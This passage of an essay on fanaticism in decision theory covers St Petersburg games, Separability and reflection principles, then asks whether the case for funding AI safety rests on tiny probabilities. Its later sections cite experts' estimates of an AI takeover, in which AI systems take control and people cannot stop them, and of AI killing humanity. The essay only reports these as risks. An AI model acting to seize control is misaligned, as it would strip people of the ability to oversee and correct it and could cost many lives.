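| First option plus galaxy | 1,000,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second option plus galaxy | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With the galaxy included, you are choosing between a 0.98 chance of 1,000,100 lives and a 0.99 chance of 100 lives. If the galaxy is irrelevant, the first option must still be better. The continuum argument depends on trades of this kind, and you can justify every other trade in the sequence in the same way. Together, they lead to Fanaticism.

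The galaxy's population is uncertain and depends on the same events as your own success. Background Independence doesn't cover such cases, so the argument needs Separability, the stronger principle that adding the same background lottery to two options doesn't change their ranking.

### The St Petersburg game against Separability

Bottomley and Williamson continued the debate over fanaticism in *Ethics* with *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024). Russell's paper replies to both arguments about distant events. He doesn't claim to know whether Fanaticism is true, but he shows that fully general versions of the principles behind these arguments count against it.

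His case against Separability adapts a proof that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane published in 2009 and Goodsell applied to population ethics in 2021. Wilkinson gives a simple version in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. This version uses the St Petersburg game, with prizes starting at 2 (probability 1/2), and an extra coin toss. A Heads ticket lets you play the game if the coin lands heads and gives you nothing if it lands tails. A Tails ticket does the reverse. The tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good.

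Suppose there is also a Heads ticket in a distant galaxy, and the same tosses decide whether it wins. If you hold a Heads ticket too, the two tickets win together and the total prize doubles. If you hold a Tails ticket, exactly one of the two wins.

| Total value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 and so on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads here, Heads there | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 … |
| Tails here, Heads there | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 … |

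The second row differs from the first only in having a one-half chance of 2 instead of a one-half chance of 0. By Stochastic Dominance, the Tails ticket is therefore better. But the two tickets were equally good before you considered the galaxy, so if Stochastic Dominance is true, Separability is false.

Fanaticism, Stochastic Dominance and Separability are thus inconsistent. For a totalist, Stochastic Dominance and Separability conflict even without Fanaticism, because the number of happy lives has no limit. So any totalist who accepts Stochastic Dominance must sometimes let a choice depend on distant events it doesn't affect. This weakens the complaint against people who deny Fanaticism, since everyone in the debate must accept some of the same strangeness.

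You can keep Separability if you give up totalism. Russell describes a theory that gives nearby events and distant events separate utilities, each with a ceiling, and adds them. On this theory, a distant galaxy can become so full of value that no improvement there could make up for a large loss here. This implication is hard to believe, but the theory satisfies Separability and Stochastic Dominance and rejects Fanaticism. Russell also proves that, given modest assumptions about how outcomes compare, any theory that satisfies both principles must reject Fanaticism.

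### Fanatics violate Negative Reflection too

Russell's result about Negative Reflection is a stronger challenge to the Indology Objection. Suppose two St Petersburg games depend on separate coins. The first pays 2, 4, 8 and so on. The second pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, with the same probabilities, so it is better by Stochastic Dominance. If you learn what the second game has paid, it will be some finite amount, and an expected value theorist thinks that playing the first game is better than any finite amount. Since this is true whatever you learn, Negative Reflection implies that the second game is not better now, which contradicts Stochastic Dominance.

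Other fanatics may not value this game so highly, but they can all construct one with the same effect. They choose a series of prizes so large that each one, at its own small probability, is better than getting the previous prize for certain. The resulting game is better than any prize it could give. Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection together therefore rule out Fanaticism. Wilkinson criticises his opponents for a conflict between what they prefer now and what they know they would conclude later, but fanatics have the same conflict, and Kosonen's money pump exploits it.

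People who think that some goods are incomparable have a separate reason to reject Negative Reflection. Suppose you can't rank a wilderness hike against a show, even if one of them comes with a free sticker. One option gives you the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. The other gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first option is better by Stochastic Dominance, because it offers the same chances plus a possible sticker. But once you know how the coin landed, you can't say that the first option is better. The same argument works if you replace the hike and the show with a long shot and a sure good that you decline to rank. So Tarsney's opponent of fanaticism, who leaves such pairs unranked, has already given up Negative Reflection, which the Indology Objection relies on.

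Russell has more sympathy for Positive Reflection, the principle that if one option would be at least as good as another whatever you learned, it is at least as good now. Suppose you can take an offer, leave it, or do some research and take it only if it then looks at least as good as leaving it. The research plan should be at least as good as leaving the offer, since it uses more information. If you would take the offer whatever you found, the plan amounts to taking it, so taking it should be at least as good as leaving it. Positive Reflection is compatible with incomparable goods, but the same argument about the two games shows that, combined with Stochastic Dominance, it also rules out Fanaticism.

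### Weaker principles that support Fanaticism

Except for the hike and the show, all of these contradictions involve infinitely many possible prizes. If Separability is restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, it is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and supports Fanaticism again. A small example illustrates Russell's proof. Compare 1 for certain with a 0.4 chance of 3. Suppose the background adds 0 if the gamble would win, and otherwise adds 1 or 2, each with a total probability of 0.3. The sure good then gives a total of 1 with probability 0.4, and 2 or 3 with probability 0.3 each. The gamble gives a total of 3 with probability 0.4, and 1 or 2 with probability 0.3 each. By Stochastic Dominance, the gamble is better with the background, so by restricted Separability it is also better without it. The same method works at any probability above zero; at 1 in 100, for example,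 a prize of 101 is enough.

The Sure Thing Principle also supports some of the same conclusions as the reflection principles without covering infinitely many possible findings, including the conclusion that at least one of Fanaticism and Negative Fanaticism is true. Russell doubts that these restrictions have a good rationale. If distant events are irrelevant because your choice doesn't affect them, it shouldn't matter whether they have finitely or infinitely many possible outcomes.

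### Wilkinson's answer

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that full Separability is false and adopts a principle he calls Separability for Independent Options. On this principle, adding a background lottery doesn't change the ranking of two options as long as the background is probabilistically independent of both, meaning that you could learn nothing about the background from how your option turned out. The principle doesn't apply to the distant Heads ticket, which depends on the same coin as your own, or to Beckstead and Thomas's galaxy. But the Cauchy distribution in Wilkinson's original argument is independent of your gamble. Since the gamble is better with that background, it must be better without it, and Fanaticism follows.

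Wilkinson prefers this to the finite restriction because a reasonable person should be uncertain among infinitely many possible values for distant events. For example, you can't completely rule out that Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game. As far as he can tell, his principle is consistent with both Fanaticism and Stochastic Dominance. In *Unbounded Utility* (2023), Goodsell argues more generally that a fairly orthodox decision theory can allow unbounded utility without contradiction, though with many surprising consequences.

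Consistency is a weak reason to believe a principle, and Wilkinson looks for a stronger one. He considers the idea that a correlated background changes how risky your options are. If you already hold a Heads ticket, for example, a second one doubles your bet, while a Tails ticket hedges it. But he rejects this defence because his principle rules out almost all concern for risk.

He relies instead on what he calls the Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle. It applies when every possible finding would leave you with the same pair of options, except for some fixed value added to all their outcomes. Under the principle, if one option would be better whatever you found, it is better now. Research on the Indus Valley meets this condition, since you would always be comparing the same gamble with the same sure good. The two St Petersburg games don't, because each possible result of the second game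 leaves you comparing the first game with a different prize. This difference between the cases makes the restriction more principled than Russell's finite one.

The defence works against someone who thinks the sure good is at least as good as the gamble, but not against someone who leaves the two unranked, meaning neither is at least as good as the other. If they would be unranked whatever you learned, Wilkinson's principle doesn't imply anything about how to rank them now, and you can prefer the gamble while you are uncertain without violating it. Wilkinson could add a requirement that options stay unranked if they would be unranked after every finding. But that requirement is so close to the separability principle he is defending that it would hardly count as independent support.

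Together with Stochastic Dominance, his principle implies far more than Fanaticism. Whenever one option has a higher expected value than another, some independent background makes it better by Stochastic Dominance. Wilkinson acknowledges that the two principles therefore imply almost every verdict of expected value theory. He meant the original paper to persuade people who reject that theory, and some of them are fanatics, such as someone whose utility is the square root of value. That person prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-five chance of saving ten, so they have to reject Wilkinson's new principle too.

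## Does the case for reducing AI risk rest on fanaticism?

Much of the interest in Fanaticism comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or nearly most, when we choose what to do now. Longtermists often multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future lives. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes a 2013 example from Bostrom. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people live on it at any time, each for a century, there will be 10^16 more lives. Lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something else that permanently ruins humanity's prospects) by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation.

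Bostrom gives a more extreme version. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10^54 years of simulated human life. Then lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred billion billion lives, even though the reduction has only a 1 in 10^20 chance of making any difference. Monton, whose threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, could accept the calculation about Earth but not this one.

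Thorstad argues that such estimates are inflated, partly because they ignore how risk accumulates. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk must average less than two in a million per century. People who worry about AI think this century's risk is tens of thousands of times higher, so surviving it secures the 10^16 lives only if later centuries are far safer.

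Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill devote a section of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) to the objection that their view relies on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which Harris says they consider one of the most pressing. Harris gives the example of spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the money could almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill reply that denying Fanaticism has implausible consequences, citing Wilkinson as well as Beckstead and Thomas, and that the probabilities may not be small enough for the objection to apply. Longtermists need Wilkinson's conclusion, and have to accept everything else it implies, only if this second reply is wrong.

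### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Whether the case for reducing AI risk rests on fanaticism depends on which probability you mean. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe differs from the chance that a whole field's work prevents one, and both differ from the chance that your own contribution determines whether one happens.

Most current estimates of the chance of catastrophe are far from tiny. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in control and people would be unable to stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, he told an interviewer that the risk over the next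 year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

An AI takeover needn't kill everyone, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. In September 2026, CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

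The newest expert survey with probabilities gives lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The chance of extinction is presumably lower in both cases.

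*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the risk that range from 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist) to below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks). LeCun's estimate is below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so someone who accepted both the estimate and the threshold could ignore AI risk. But such wide disagreement makes it hard to be confident in a very low number. If you think there is even a 1 in 100 chance that the people who say 10 per cent are right, your own estimate should be at least 1 in 1,000.

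It is harder to say how far safety work can lower the risk. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no current approach on its own has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. A chance of one in a hundred would still be enormous by the standards of the debate about Fanaticism, but we couldn't infer from it how much an extra billion dollars would achieve.

### A $10,000 gift

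Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and $10 billion of safety work would lower this to 9 per cent. The work then has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding whether humanity survives. A gift of $10,000 is a millionth of the money, so on average it has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding this. With 8 billion people alive, the gift would prevent 80 deaths in expectation. The same money spent on bednets would prevent five, at the price of $2,000 per death prevented in Dyson's Wager.

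This calculation leaves out future generations, so Thorstad's objection doesn't affect it. But it depends heavily on the invented drop from 10 to 9 per cent. In Harris's example, $1 billion buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is 80,000 deaths averted in expectation, at $12,500 each, so bednets would be better unless you count future people. To avert more deaths than bednets among people alive today, the $10 billion gift must lower the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. People who agree about Fanaticism can still disagree about whether it would lower the risk that much.

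### Should you discount your own chance or the group's?

Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes one in a million as a conservative threshold for taking a probability seriously, and observes that people routinely guard against risks of this size in aviation. Someone who ignores anything less likely than that would ignore the $10,000 gift but count a single gift of $1 million, which just reaches the threshold, even though a hundred gifts of $10,000 add up to the same amount. If a million potential donors reason this way, nobody gives and the risk stays at 10 per cent, which means 80 million more deaths in expectation.

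Kosonen makes a similar point about an asteroid that will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems each have only a tiny chance of deflecting the asteroid, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, each avoids a small sacrifice, and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

The threshold could instead apply to a group's chance of success, but then you need a way to choose the group. If eight billion people each take an independent one-in-a-billion gamble, at least one of them will almost certainly win, so a group threshold would let them all gamble and would no longer exclude much. Dyson's Wager is different because its donors all win or lose together. A group rule therefore works best for people who contribute to the same project, as AI safety donors do. Even then, it doesn't fully settle whether an individual should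 give. If nobody else is going to donate, the fact that a million gifts would have had a 1 in 100 chance of success gives that person little reason to donate.

The asteroid is part of Kosonen's broader case, in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism. Kosonen answers three arguments, as Harris explains. The first is that your own chance of making a difference is negligible. The second is that the risks themselves are too unlikely to count, but this depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. Extinction at noon next Tuesday is below any sensible probability threshold, while extinction this century isn't, and the simplest discounting rule doesn't specify which description to use. The third is that a vast future is too unlikely to count. That is a problem for Bostrom's calculation about simulated minds, but humanity only has to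 last a few more centuries for the future to contain many times today's population.

In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that people who discount small probabilities should still be longtermists. This seems right about the risks and the size of the future. The reply about making a difference is weaker because it requires discounters to think as a group, and someone who discounts because they will almost certainly achieve nothing may refuse to.

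### You can reject Fanaticism and still give

Whether you accept Fanaticism doesn't determine whether you prefer the $10,000 gift to the bednets. Suppose you apply your theory only to the number of lives you save.

| View | Implies Fanaticism? | Score of the gift | Score of saving five lives | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value theory | Yes | 80 | 5 | Gift |
| Utility is the square root of lives saved | Yes | 0.0009 | 2.24 | Bednets |
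| Risk-weighted expected utility with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Yes | 0.0000008 | 5 | Bednets |
| Bounded utility, 1 − e^(−*n*/1,000,000,000) | No | 0.00000001 | 0.000000005 | Gift |
| Ignoring chances below one in a million | No | 0 | 5 | Bednets |

At these odds, people who hold the second or third view would require a prize much larger than 8 billion lives. Someone with the bounded utility function rejects Fanaticism but still gives to AI safety, because the function's upper limit is high enough for billions of lives to count for a great deal. If you replace the billion in that function with anything below about 500 million, bednets become the better choice.

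A totalist might object that you should also count the value in the rest of the universe. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) shows that enough uncertainty about this value, like the uncertainty about ancient Egypt, can make gambles with a higher expected value better by Stochastic Dominance. He suggests that Stochastic Dominance favours long shots with probabilities down to roughly one in a billion, even for people who reject Fanaticism. It needn't favour long shots with still smaller probabilities, so you may refuse the most extreme gambles.

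The $10,000 gift is within this range. If your uncertainty about the rest of the universe follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least 500 million lives, and is independent of what happens on Earth, the gift is more likely than the bednets to reach any given level of total value. That isn't much uncertainty, since nobody knows whether other planets are inhabited. Anyone who accepts Stochastic Dominance and cares about total value should therefore prefer the gift, including someone with the risk function *p*². The argument is weakest in assuming that the distribution has very heavy tails, because it is hard to say what evidence could show that your uncertainty about distant galaxies has them.

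### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that risk aversion may count against preventing extinction, because a long future could be miserable. In an invented example, extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 0.7 chance of leading to a happy future worth 100 and a 0.3 chance of leading to a miserable one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 40. But a risk-averse person with the risk function *p*² gives the 0.7 chance of the happy future a weight of only 0.7² = 0.49. Survival is then worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, which is worse than extinction.

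Buchak thinks that when you choose for other people, you should be highly risk-avoidant by default, especially if most of them live in the future. Pettigrew uses this to argue that even someone who isn't personally averse to risk may have to favour extinction. In a later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he says many people will take this conclusion to refute the moral assumptions behind it, but he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

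Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024) disputes the claim about choosing for future generations. Respecting someone's attitude to risk makes sense when you know who will bear the risk. But whether humanity survives determines which people will exist, and Mogensen argues that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes both respects them when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it isn't.

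Another reply is that there are ways to avoid a miserable future besides extinction. In the example above, lowering the chance of misery from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the score of survival from −2 to 28. So a risk-averse person could have good reason to work on making the future better, which is part of what many people in AI safety try to do. Whether they can lower the chance of misery enough is an empirical question.

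*How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson 2023) argues against critics who think longtermism would be false even if we had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people, and who therefore think they can reject it without examining whether we do. Wilkinson proves a series of impossibility results against these critics and suspects that their position is harder to accept than longtermism. He thinks critics would do better to argue about the facts. The results don't establish that promising ways of helping the far future exist, so they don't help someone decide where to give $10,000.

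### Would a fanatic work on AI safety?

If Wilkinson is right, his argument may support too much. For a fanatic, any chance of infinitely many blissful lives is better than 80 lives, or even 10^16. A consistent fanatic would therefore seem to have to abandon ordinary AI safety work for positronium research, or for something even stranger.

Supporters of AI safety can reply that their case doesn't require Fanaticism. The case for the $10,000 gift relies on a single probability, 1 in 100 million, and doesn't commit them to accepting every smaller one. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, adds that it is hard to find a view that rules out mainstream longtermist projects without also ruling out wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. He also thinks prioritizing extinction prevention above everything else would be naive if the chance of success were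 one in a quadrillion. This reply is good enough for most donors, but anyone who sets a threshold between those two probabilities must still accept one of the unwelcome consequences that Wilkinson describes.

A fanatic might say instead that the strange gambles cancel out, because for every tiny chance that an action leads to infinite bliss, there may be a similar chance that it prevents infinite bliss. But nobody has a reason to expect the two chances to be exactly equal, and for a fanatic, a difference of 1 in 10^100 is enough to decide between actions.

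A more convincing argument is that preventing extinction is the best way to pursue the strange prizes. A surviving civilisation can spend thousands of years finding out whether the universe has the structure Dyson needed. Suppose your gift has a 1 in 100 million chance of saving humanity, and a surviving humanity has some chance *q* of creating infinitely many blissful lives that wouldn't otherwise exist. The gift then gives you a better chance of the infinite prize than Wilkinson's 1 in 10^100 if *q* is above 1 in 10^92. On those numbers, a fanatic should fund AI safety, but would have to switch as soon as an even stranger project offered better odds.
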